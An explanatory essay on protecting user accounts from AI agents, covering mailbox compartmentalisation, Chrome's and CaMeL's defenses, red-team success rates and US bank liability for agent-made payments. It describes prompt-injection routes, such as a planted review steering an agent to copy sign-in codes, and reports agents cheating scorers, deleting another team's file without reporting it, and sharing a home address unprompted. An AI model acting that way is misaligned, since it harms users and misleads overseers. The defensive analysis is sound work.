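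Running an agent on the provider's computer keeps it away from the user's laptop but not from the accounts the user connects. Muse users, for example, can connect a bank account through a service called Plaid, according to *Nothing To Be A-Muse-d About* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a guide to talking friends and family out of the product.

An agent may copy everything in an account before the user disconnects it. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri says an agent with access to a credit card account can take in its whole transaction history within a second. Turning off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received. Users therefore have a reason to type in a capped card's number instead of connecting the card account, since the number doesn't reveal past purchases.

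### The mailbox opens other accounts

None of these measures helps much if the agent can open the user's main mailbox, where password-reset links arrive. Most websites accept anyone who opens such a link as the account's owner. Some skip the password and email a link or code for each sign-in. An attacker can request either kind of message by typing Ruth's email address into a website. If the attacker can also manipulate an agent that reads her mail, the agent may pass on the link or code.

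In a case from June 2026, hackers said they had broken into prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email address linked to each one, according to *Whoops*. The Obama White House account was among those taken over around that time. The website accepted the address the hackers supplied, so they didn't need to read anyone's inbox.

Suppose Ruth has used her main email address for 40 online accounts. Ten require a second proof that doesn't go through email, such as a code from an authenticator app. The other 30 require only an emailed link, and eight of those are with shops and airlines.

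| What the agent can open | Accounts an attacker could take over through it |
|---|---|
| Main mailbox, reading and sending | 30 |
| Main mailbox, reading only, plus a browser | 30 |
| A new mailbox to which she has moved the eight shop and airline accounts | 8 |
| A mailbox that receives everything those eight companies send to her main address | 8 |
| A mailbox that receives only their receipts and bills | 0, if the filter works |

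Read-only access protects Ruth less here than it seems to, because a reset link only has to be read. It prevents the agent from writing to her sister or deleting the evidence, so Ruth might notice a reset email she never requested, but the attacker may already have used the link by then. A read-only agent is much safer if it has no browser or other way to send data out, though Simon Willison's examples of images and links show that these routes are easy to overlook.

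The fourth row describes a flaw in the forwarding rules Ruth set up earlier. A shop often sends receipts and password resets from the same address, so a rule that forwards everything from the shop forwards both. Ruth can narrow the rule to messages with words like "receipt" or "your bill," and hold back any with "password," "code" or "sign in." This filter will miss some bills, but that is less harmful than forwarding a reset link. She can test the rule by requesting a password reset from one shop and checking where the email arrives.

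Ruth's main email account also has a recovery address, where the email company sends help if she can't sign in. Many people would enter their other mailbox there. If Ruth enters the one her agent uses, someone who controls that mailbox may be able to take over her main one, and with it all 30 accounts. The recovery address should be a third mailbox that no agent can open. It can be one she otherwise never uses, as long as she keeps its password somewhere safe and signs in occasionally so the company doesn't close it.

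A second sign-in step reduces the number of accounts at risk, but only if the agent can't see the second proof. A code sent by email or text message gives no extra protection if the user has let the agent read those messages. An authenticator app on a phone the agent doesn't control is better. The main mailbox and the bank are the accounts to start with.

Many websites also offer a button to sign in with a Google, Apple or Microsoft account. A grant to read Gmail doesn't let an agent use that button. But if Ruth signs in to Google in the agent's browser so the agent can read her mail, it may also be able to sign in to every site where she has used the button, without needing a reset email. For mail, a grant is therefore safer than a browser login, even if both let the agent read the same messages.

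### When the task needs the sensitive information

Some leaks happen even when every boundary between compartments holds. In September 2026, for example, Matt Robb, a YouTuber in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. That night he wrote on Threads that the agent had "told people my address and agreed a lowball price," according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

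Robb's screenshots show what Muse told him afterward. The buyer reached his building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told the buyer that Robb was there, though he wasn't. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him.

Whether Muse exceeded its permission is disputed. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, said the agent had always followed direct instructions and asked correctly for permission in similar reports the company had investigated. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. On September 28, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the evidence fit either account. Sataua reported that Meta had talked with Robb by mid-October about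 what went wrong, but Sataua's article doesn't settle who was right.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026). He may have expected the replies to answer questions about the keyboard, but the software handled his address like any other detail it could give a buyer. Meta (2026) had already announced a similar Marketplace feature in March, in which its AI could automatically answer buyers with details from the listing, including the price and pickup location. That feature is separate from Muse, so it doesn't explain what happened, but it shows that sending a buyer the pickup location can be normal behavior for such software.

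A separate mailbox, browser profile or laptop would not have helped Robb. The agent needed a pickup location to sell the keyboard, and the buyer was the right person to receive it eventually. In Helen Nissenbaum's terms, the information and the recipient may both have been appropriate, but the condition for sharing was not met because Robb had not agreed that this buyer could come at this time. The maximum loss on his payment card was also irrelevant, since the harm was a stranger outside his home at night.

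Arntz suggests arranging to meet in a public place. This protects the seller because the agent no longer has the home address to give away, and the sale can still go ahead. Other tasks allow similar substitutions:

- An agent booking a restaurant can ask for a table without stairs and doesn't need to know about the user's hip operation.
- An agent arranging a delivery can use a parcel locker.
- An agent finding a time for a clinic appointment can work from a calendar that shows only when the user is busy.

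Giving an agent a substitute for private information protects that information only if the agent can't find the original elsewhere. If Robb had given Muse a café as the meeting place but left his address in its memory or in an old message, Muse might still have told a buyer who asked where he lived.

No such substitute works for an insurance claim, because the insurer needs the actual medical bill. The user can give the agent only the bill for that claim, in a conversation without access to other mail, and approve the final message. For Robb, an approval step would have been useful just before the agent gave out the address or accepted a time. An agent that could draft replies but not send them would have stopped there, even if it didn't understand why a home address is sensitive.

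### People who can't easily separate

People who can't set up a second computer or keep their accounts to themselves have fewer options, but separating accounts often works when separating devices doesn't.

iPhones don't offer separate user accounts, and not every Android phone does. The operating system still keeps each app's data separate, so an agent's app normally can't open a banking app's files on the same phone. That protection weakens if the user lets the agent see or control the screen, or read notifications, which may contain login codes.

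A person with only one phone can still have a second email address, a card with a spending limit and a cloud agent. A spare laptop would add little for a cloud agent. Their greater risk is a thief who picks up the phone while it is unlocked and finds the main mailbox, the agent and the authenticator app together. Setting the screen to lock quickly and putting a separate lock on the banking app reduce this risk.

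**Shared family accounts.** If Paul and his wife have shared a mailbox for fifteen years and he connects an agent to it, the agent can read her messages from her doctor. Ordinary permission settings can't limit it to his messages, and she may not know he has connected it. Either of them can also expose the mailbox by being careless, however careful the other is.

Paul and his wife could forward only the household bills to a new address and connect the agent there. The agent could then help Paul with the electricity bill without access to either person's letters, and both could keep using the old mailbox. A shared shopping account is harder to separate, because it contains both people's orders and usually a saved card. Paul could open his own account for the agent, without the family's main card, but he may lose a shared subscription or delivery discount. On a family computer, he should also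 check that the agent's browser profile isn't syncing with his wife's.

Paul looks after his mother's affairs. He knows her email and bank passwords and wants an agent to keep track of her appointments and prescriptions. If he connects her accounts to his own agent, a malicious message to either of them could expose information about both. Her medical details might also appear in something the agent writes for him.

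It would be safer for Paul to use a separate agent account for his mother, or to leave her accounts unconnected and type in the dates himself. Many banks and clinics can give a relative their own login, sometimes limited to viewing. That lets Paul help without using her password, and lets his mother or the bank withdraw his access without locking her out. He should not pass that login to the agent, since the bank or clinic gave it to him alone.

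Separation can't protect Paul's mother from Paul if he controls her phone, passwords and recovery address. Most carers are trustworthy, but a person who depends on one may be unable to check. Paul's mother could ask her bank to alert Ruth, too, about large payments. If Paul falls ill, Ruth will need to know which accounts the agent can use and how to disconnect it, which is easier with two accounts than with twenty.

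## What built-in protections do and how much risk they leave

Paul's mother will probably never set up a second mailbox or a browser profile. If she uses an agent, she depends on whatever protection its maker has built in. That protection takes no effort on her part, and in some products it is now quite elaborate.

Suppose she asks the agent in Chrome, Google's browser, to reorder her usual cat food from a pet shop's website. An attacker has posted a customer review there, using one sentence to instruct the agent to open her email and copy the newest sign-in code into a form on another site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the defenses against such an attack. Parker works on Chrome's security team, so this is Google's own account of its design.

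### How Chrome checks each step

Google first trains Gemini, the model behind the agent, on known attacks so that it learns to carry on with the user's request. It also uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs the model to put the user's instructions ahead of anything on the page. A separate program scans each page for text meant to manipulate an agent and can block actions based on that text. These measures make the agent less likely to obey the review, but Parker still calls a model that reads web pages "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection.

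If the agent is misled by the review, it will propose a step such as opening her email. Before the browser carries out any step, a model called the User Alignment Critic judges whether it serves the user's request. Opening her email doesn't help to buy cat food, so the critic should veto it. The agent then has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to her.

The reviewer gets only a description of the proposed step, not the web page itself, so the attacker can't write to it directly. But it also has less information, which makes it worse at catching a lie about the facts than a change of goal. If the planted review claimed that a 12-kilogram bag had replaced the usual 2-kilogram one, the agent might put the larger bag in the cart, and the reviewer would find that the step fits the request.

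Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent can use for each task. It keeps two lists:

- readable sites, whose content the agent may take in
- writable sites, where the agent may also click and type

A gatekeeper decides which sites go on the lists, and like the reviewer it isn't given untrusted web content. For the cat food, the pet shop would be writable and a page of feeding advice might be readable. Her email would be on neither list, so the agent couldn't open it even if it treated everything in the review as true. The agent also couldn't type a code into the attacker's form, because it can send information only to writable sites. The browser hides advertisements that load from unrelated sites, and ordinary code checks any web address the model makes up, since an address can carry stolen data.

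These lists restore some of the separation between websites that agents had weakened, but they don't help within a single site. A review on the pet shop's own page could still influence what the agent orders there. The first version also tracked only the writable sites, which made it simpler than the design. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent was reading frames from other sites. Google planned to adjust the system as it learned how the limits affected people's tasks, so the current version may be stricter.

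Some steps also need the user's approval. Chrome asks before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model can't access the password itself. The agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages. This protection is less reliable because recognizing that a button on an unfamiliar site places an order takes judgment, while code can check a web address against a fixed list.

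### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Chrome's reviewer is partly inspired by CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. CaMeL goes further by locking in the plan before any model reads what a stranger wrote. Suppose Paul asks an agent to send his plumber the photo requested in the plumber's last email.

1. A planning model sees only Paul's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, works out which photo the plumber wants, finds the photo and sends it.
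2. Another model reads the email. It has no tools, so it can't open or send anything. It only fills in a blank in the program, in this case the description of the photo.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks that record against fixed rules. One rule might allow private files to go only to addresses in Paul's contacts.

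If an attacker plants "also forward his bank letters" in the email, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding letters and the model that reads the email can't add one. The attacker can still change what goes in the blank, for instance to describe a photo of Paul's passport instead of the leaking pipe. Only a rule about passports, or Paul himself, would prevent that.

The plan is safe no matter how persuasive the planted sentence is. This comes close to the clean division between instructions and data that Eric Lawrence wondered about. But like Tsai and Bagdasarian's task-specific rules, this approach can't handle a request such as "do whatever the plumber's email asks." Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones will lead to more refusals or approval prompts.

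Chrome's planning model, by contrast, reads web pages as it works. This lets it handle surprises, such as an out-of-stock product, but it lacks CaMeL's guarantee about the plan.

### What protects a dot

A dot browses on its own cloud computer, so a malicious download normally ends up there and not on the user's laptop. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that when the user hasn't asked for anything, a dot looks for ways to help by reading connected apps with read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. Read-only tools are a good choice for unsupervised work because a dot that reads a planted email can't use them to reply. But it may remember what it read and use it later in a task where it can act.

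Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes how the sign-ins work, based on OpenAI's help pages rather than a test. With the password manager 1Password, the user picks a saved login, checks the website's address and approves. The model never receives the password. The dot then stays signed in without further approval until the session expires. Clearing the cookies in the cloud browser's settings signs it out sooner. None of this protects a password the user pastes into the chat.

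OpenAI treats a dot's actions differently depending on how much harm they could do.

| Action | What happens, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Reading connected apps in the background | The dot uses read-only tools |
| Opening a new website | The dot asks first if the user has chosen "Always ask" |
| Making a payment or booking | The dot is designed to ask first |
| Changing a password or transferring money | The user has to take over |

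Custom Rules let users set preferences for when a dot may act, and OpenAI runs a separate check before it does. Such checks can fail. The reviewer in Codex failed in about a tenth of artificial cases, and the check on dots may do better or worse. Like any approval setting, a Custom Rule is worth testing on something unimportant first.

Since December 2, users have also been able to watch a dot's background work and stop or redirect it. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so that people can forward it a particular thread. Users could then easily share one receipt instead of a whole mailbox. But if the address accepted mail from anyone, strangers could write directly to the agent.

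OpenAI says its defenses against planted instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it." ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). It therefore protects people largely by preventing them from using the agent.

### How often attacks still succeed

On October 7, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update on two of its models. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside material. About 2.9% of the hidden instructions therefore worked, and an agent that reads email faces that kind all the time. The percentage doesn't show how many attacks OpenAI tried, whether the attackers adapted,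 or which safeguards were on, so it doesn't measure the risk of using a dot.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic says it ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it adds in its products, so the products may be more resistant. But Anthropic also found that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

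The best published result is still the test of Anthropic's programming agent in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, explains that these were 72 scenarios, each run ten times, with the agent's automatic safety check on. If a scenario nearly always turns out the same way, the repeats add little information. The test is then only about as informative as 72 attempts, and the true success rate could be as high as one in 24 instead of one in 240.

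Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for this particular agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. He set up a website so that the agent ended up running his program while trying to complete an ordinary request. Because he never told the model to do anything harmful, a filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to find. The two results are compatible because the commissioned test measured resistance to 72 prepared scenarios, while Rehberger measured what one skilled person could do with time to study the target. An attacker like him probably won't target most people's mailboxes, but others can copy his method once he has found it.

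Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models with large numbers of human attackers. Its relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a round held from November 16 to 27. The 4,508 participants, who could adapt their attacks as they went, sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model's defenses. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. The contests include attempts to talk a model into forbidden behavior as well as prompt injection, so these figures don't measure prompt injection alone.

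No provider's models seem to be immune to attack. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and says it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks have worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a perfect score on the other benchmarks showed only that their attacks were too weak.

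### What a small rate adds up to

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the same calculation used earlier for a filter that catches 95% of attacks. The table applies it to Gray Swan's best and worst models and to the failure rate for GPT-6 Sol.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
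|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Nearly 100% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since an email that failed once may fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, 2.87% of wordings always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who sends one wording 100 times still has only a 2.87% chance. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the rates in the table.

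Only 1,179 participants (26%) in Gray Swan's contest ever succeeded, though participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of succeeding, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. Skill probably accounts for much of the difference, although many of those who failed may have sent just a few messages, and the models varied. A user's risk therefore depends a great deal on whether skilled attackers share their methods.

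A criminal can also send one email to many people. If 100,000 people have agents that read it, a 0.3% success rate means about 300 hijacked agents on average, which may be enough for the criminal. The actual number could be much higher or lower if the same wording works on nearly everyone's agent or on nobody's.

Combining protections reduces risk. Suppose a model obeys 2.87% of planted instructions and a reviewer misses one in ten of the resulting actions. If the two fail independently, 0.287% of the instructions get through, and the chance of at least one successful attack in 100 attempts falls from 95% to 25%. But Chrome's reviewer is also built with Gemini, so the two models may share some weaknesses, and the reviewer adds no protection against wording that fools both. A list of permitted sites works differently from a language model, which is a good reason to have both.

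### When the agent itself misbehaves

A model could resist every malicious instruction planted in the material it reads and still do things its user never wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these risks separately, with prompt injection under "Robustness" and obeying restrictions under "Alignment." A good score on resisting prompt injection is weak evidence that a model will obey restrictions.

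In December 2026 Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. It tested each of 20 models in 25 scenarios where the model could fool the system scoring its work, defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. At home, an agent might delete someone else's photos to make room in a family's cloud storage.

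OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The company's name alone is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A user may not know which model an agent uses, or notice when the provider changes it.

These figures measure how agents behave in test scenarios, not how much they harm consumers. Many household tasks don't give agents the opportunity to cheat that these scenarios do, so an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would not ruin six in ten of the cat food orders Paul's mother gave it.

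Even so, the tests may reveal something about more serious settings, a view Cawley (2026) relays in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

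An agent's behavior also depends on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected." These agents worked in teams and shared their work, so the figures don't carry over to one person's agent. But they suggest that a cheating rate measured on new agents may not hold for an agent that has months of memories or works with other agents.

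Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents in actual use, mostly from programmer communities. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified the events. The model labeled 43% as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, the technical name for cheating of this kind, though a report can have several labels. It rated nearly four fifths of the incidents as negligible or minor, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A model that almost never cheats might still annoy its user by doing too much.

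### What an agent can do with no extra precautions

The same failure rate matters much more for some tasks than for others. If one planted review has a 0.3% chance of making an agent waste $24 on the wrong cat food, the average loss is 7 cents, which is hardly worth a minute of anyone's time to prevent. If one planted email has the same chance of costing Ruth her $8,000, the average loss is $24 per email.

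The next table assumes a product with protections like those of Chrome or dots, and a user who makes no special arrangements.

| Task | What could still go wrong | Reasonable without extra effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights or find opening hours, without signing in | A false or biased answer | Yes |
| Fill a shopping cart and leave the payment to the user | The wrong item, which the user can see before paying | Yes |
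| Warn about clashes in an ordinary calendar, with reading only | A planted invitation with a false time | Yes |
| Sort the main mailbox and send replies | Private letters or a password-reset link could reach a stranger | No |
| Keep an eye on a bank account | The agent could reveal balances and past payments | No |

In the first three tasks, the user can check the result, and a mistake usually does little harm. A mistake in the third would matter more if the calendar were full of medical appointments. The protections also lower the risk in the last two, but a single successful attack could cause serious harm that the user can't undo.

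The protections also don't control what the company keeps. For example, Xcelcor says users currently can't view or delete a dot's individual memories. A diagnosis can therefore remain in the agent's memory even if the protections stop an attacker from stealing it.

Built-in protections also can't show the agent what its user would have wanted. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* contrasts an agent that finds a better deal on an internet bill with one that signs the user up with a new provider. Suppose Ruth, who pays $60 a month, asks her agent to get her a cheaper deal. It finds one for $45 with a two-year contract, which would save her $360. The provider is genuine, its website belongs on the writable list, and the model never sees her password. A reviewing model would find that the contract fits her request. But Ruth is thinking of moving next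 year and hasn't told anyone, so two years is too long for her.

Designers could reasonably be required to provide better defaults, which can ensure that the agent asks before it signs a contract. Ruth might then remember the move, provided the prompt shows how long the contract lasts.

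## Who bears the loss when an agent misuses an account

None of these protections determines who bears the loss when an agent moves money its user didn't want moved. US banks spent much of autumn 2026 trying to make their customers bear it. A federal law from 1978, written when cash machines were new, largely determines whether they can.

### The banks' restrictions and new terms

Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that by September, a coalition of global banks thought shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address it.

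*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the limits that three of the largest banks announced within about a week in mid-October. JPMorgan Chase said on its results call that it would keep outside agents out of client accounts until it had built tools to protect customers, and warned that "rogue agents" could number in the thousands. Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments an AI had authorized. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still give some data-sharing services read-only access. The brokerage Charles Schwab took the same position that week and was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

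These blocks were far from complete. On October 22, Axios reported that agents were inside customers' accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that some agents had tried to make transactions and that banks found it hard to tell an agent from a person. A bank that can't reliably keep agents out has a strong interest in deciding beforehand who pays for any losses they cause.

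In its November changes, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that warns customers not to use outside AI agents with their accounts. PYMNTS reported the addition on November 20 in *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). If customers use an outside agent anyway, Citi will treat whatever it does as authorized by the customer, along with whatever anyone else does with a login leaked from the agent. Customers are responsible for an agent's misreadings and for actions beyond the authority they gave it, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law," but the sentence about leaked logins contains no such exception. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an agent's action was valid, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) has similar terms for wires and other transfers.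 Citi's own AI tools are exempt from the new section.

Wells Fargo's change took effect on November 24, and continuing to use online banking after that date counted as acceptance. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." The agreement itself is firmer, judging by the passages quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). An agent's transactions "are deemed" to be the customer's own, even when the agent acted on manipulated input such as a prompt injection. Customers must also keep evidence that they withdrew an agent's access and show it to the bank on request. These terms too are subject to applicable law.

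| Bank | Restriction on outside agents | Who pays, according to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced in October that it would block them | Customers could be liable |
| Bank of America | Limited their access to deposits in October | Customers could be liable |
| Citi | Did not let them log in or make transactions, as of October | The customer, under terms added in November |
| Wells Fargo | Reserves the right to block them | The customer, under terms in force since November 24 |

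The liability entries for the first two banks come from Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (November 29, 2026). These entries are warnings and may not match the wording of the banks' contracts.

On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed a report that regulators were examining whether such liability policies are unfair. The tone had changed since October, when Albu reported that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can support a bank's efforts to block agents and still object to how the bank divides losses when an agent gains access.

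### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what people can lose when somebody else takes money electronically from their personal accounts. Regulation E, the federal rule that puts the Act into practice, covers most debit card payments and online transfers but not business accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

- someone other than the customer started it
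- that person had no actual authority to do so
- the customer got no benefit from it

However, a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the card, password or other means of access. This exception ends once the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

Under the official commentary on Regulation E, an account holder who gives a helper access is liable even if the helper takes more than they were allowed to. If Paul gives his nephew a debit card and PIN to withdraw $40, and the nephew takes $400, Paul bears the whole loss unless he had already told the bank that his nephew was no longer allowed to use the card.

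When a transfer counts as unauthorized, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. Suppose Paul learns on Monday that a thief has his password. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and, if nobody stops him, $700 on Friday.

| When Paul tells the bank | What he can lose |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 of the $300, and the $700 is never taken |
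| The following Monday | $500, because $50 plus the $700 he could have prevented exceeds the $500 limit |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the theft | Up to $500 as before, plus everything the thief takes between the 60th day and his report |

For the second row, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the Friday theft. A single $1,000 theft on Tuesday would still cost Paul only $50 if he reported it a week later, since reporting by Wednesday would not have stopped it.

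Under the commentary, a customer's carelessness does not raise these limits, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. If a transfer is disputed, the bank must prove that it was authorized. Customers cannot sign away their rights under the Act, so a bank can offer more protection than the Act requires but not less.

### Whether an agent is "a person"

Congress had relatives and thieves in mind, not software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. This may help the customer, because the exception covers only a person who received the password. But it also gives the bank an argument, because a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the customer started it. If the agent is only software, the bank can reply that Paul started the payment himself with a complicated tool, as he would with a scheduled payment.

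Older law on automated contracts supports the bank here. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that covers contracts made by "electronic agents." Under its official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for what it does. The drafters had much more predictable programs in mind, but they did not make the rule depend on predictability.

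The bank can also argue that the company behind the agent is a person. If Paul types his bank password into software run by OpenAI or Meta, he has arguably given that company the means of access, and the nephew's rule applies. This argument is weaker if Paul runs an open-source agent on his own laptop, because no company receives the password, or if the software stores the password where neither the model nor the company's staff can read it. In those cases the bank would probably return to the tool argument.

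A customer can argue that someone who never had any authority, such as a criminal who planted an instruction, caused the transfer. This is a better argument than insisting that the agent isn't a person, which gains the customer little, but it isn't available when the agent simply made a mistake.

### One $1,000 loss in four versions

Suppose Paul gives an agent the password to his personal checking account.

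**The agent misreads an instruction.** Paul tells his agent to pay a roofer a $1,000 deposit once the roofer sends a written guarantee. The agent mistakes a brochure for the guarantee and pays, and the roofer won't return the money. The bank almost certainly doesn't have to reimburse Paul. If the agent counts as a tool, Paul made the payment himself, and if its maker counts as a person he gave access to, the maker exceeded its authority just as the nephew did. Paul can still pursue the roofer or the agent's maker.

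**A web page deceives the agent.** While comparing roofers, the agent reads a planted instruction and sends $1,000 to a criminal. Paul would argue that the criminal started the transfer by manipulating the agent. The commentary supports him, because it treats a transfer as unauthorized when someone obtained the card or password from the customer by fraud or robbery. The bank would answer that the criminal never obtained the password, and that Paul chose to give it to the agent, which made the payment. Both arguments are reasonable, and the text of the rule doesn't settle which is right.

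Who bears the loss matters because Ruth's full plan can't be worth it for the money alone if her bank has to refund all but $50.

**A thief steals the stored password** by breaking into the agent company's systems, then logs in to Paul's bank. Paul never gave this thief anything, so the exception shouldn't apply, and he should lose no more than $50 if he reports the theft in time. Citi's terms provide the opposite. The case is harder if the thief signs in to Paul's agent account and has the agent make the payment, because the transfer then again comes from something Paul gave access to.

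**A thief acts after Paul has told the bank.** On Monday Paul disconnects the agent and tells the bank by phone that the agent is no longer authorized and that others may have his password. On Wednesday, before he has changed the password, a thief uses the agent's stored copy to take $1,000. Paul should lose nothing, because the $50 and $500 limits count only transfers made before the bank had notice. His delay in changing the password doesn't increase his liability, just as writing a PIN on a card wouldn't.

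| Case | Paul's likely loss under federal law | Under Citi's new section | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads him | $1,000 | $1,000 | For a human helper, yes; very likely the same for software |
| Web page deceives the agent | $1,000, or $50 if he reports promptly | $1,000 | No |
| Thief uses the stolen password | $50 if he reports promptly | $1,000 | The law seems clear, but the terms contradict it |
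| Thief acts after notice | $0 | No exception for withdrawn access | Yes, if Paul can show that he told the bank |

The fourth result depends on telling the bank, not just pressing "Disconnect" in the agent's settings. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) similarly treated a human delegate's transactions as authorized until the customer had told the bank and the bank had had a reasonable opportunity to act. But a delegate gets a separate username and password, and the customer can limit some delegates to viewing. An agent that logs in with Paul's own password has no such limits, and the bank has no separate login to cancel.

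The customer's loss also depends on the type of payment. A different federal law covers credit cards and limits the customer's loss from unauthorized use to $50, with no two-day deadline. But the limit does not apply if whoever used the card appeared to have the cardholder's permission, and a shop could argue that an agent with the card number did. Wire transfers have mostly fallen outside the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. New York's attorney general has disputed this in a case about Citibank customers who lost money to fraud, and in January 2025 a federal judge allowed part of that claim to proceed. Until higher courts settle the point, a wire transfer is riskier for the customer than a debit card payment of the same amount.

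### Whether the new terms would stand

Where the Act already puts the loss on the customer, as in the first case, the terms mostly restate the law. They also have effect where the Act doesn't apply, such as on business accounts.

The clause on leaked logins is the most vulnerable. If the Act limits Paul's loss from a stolen password to $50, a contract that labels the theft "authorized" takes that right away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E, considered a very similar clause in 2021 guidance. It concluded that a bank could not rely on an agreement that removed the protections from customers who had shared account information with a third party. The guidance does not bind courts, and it was not about AI agents. It fits the stolen password well but the deceived agent less well, because there the dispute is over whether the customer had any protection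 to waive.

Citi's disclaimer of any duty to investigate has a similar weakness, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorized transfer. The bank normally has 10 business days, or 45 days if it returns the money in the meantime. Citi could argue that the clause means only that it need not check an agent's authority before making a payment.

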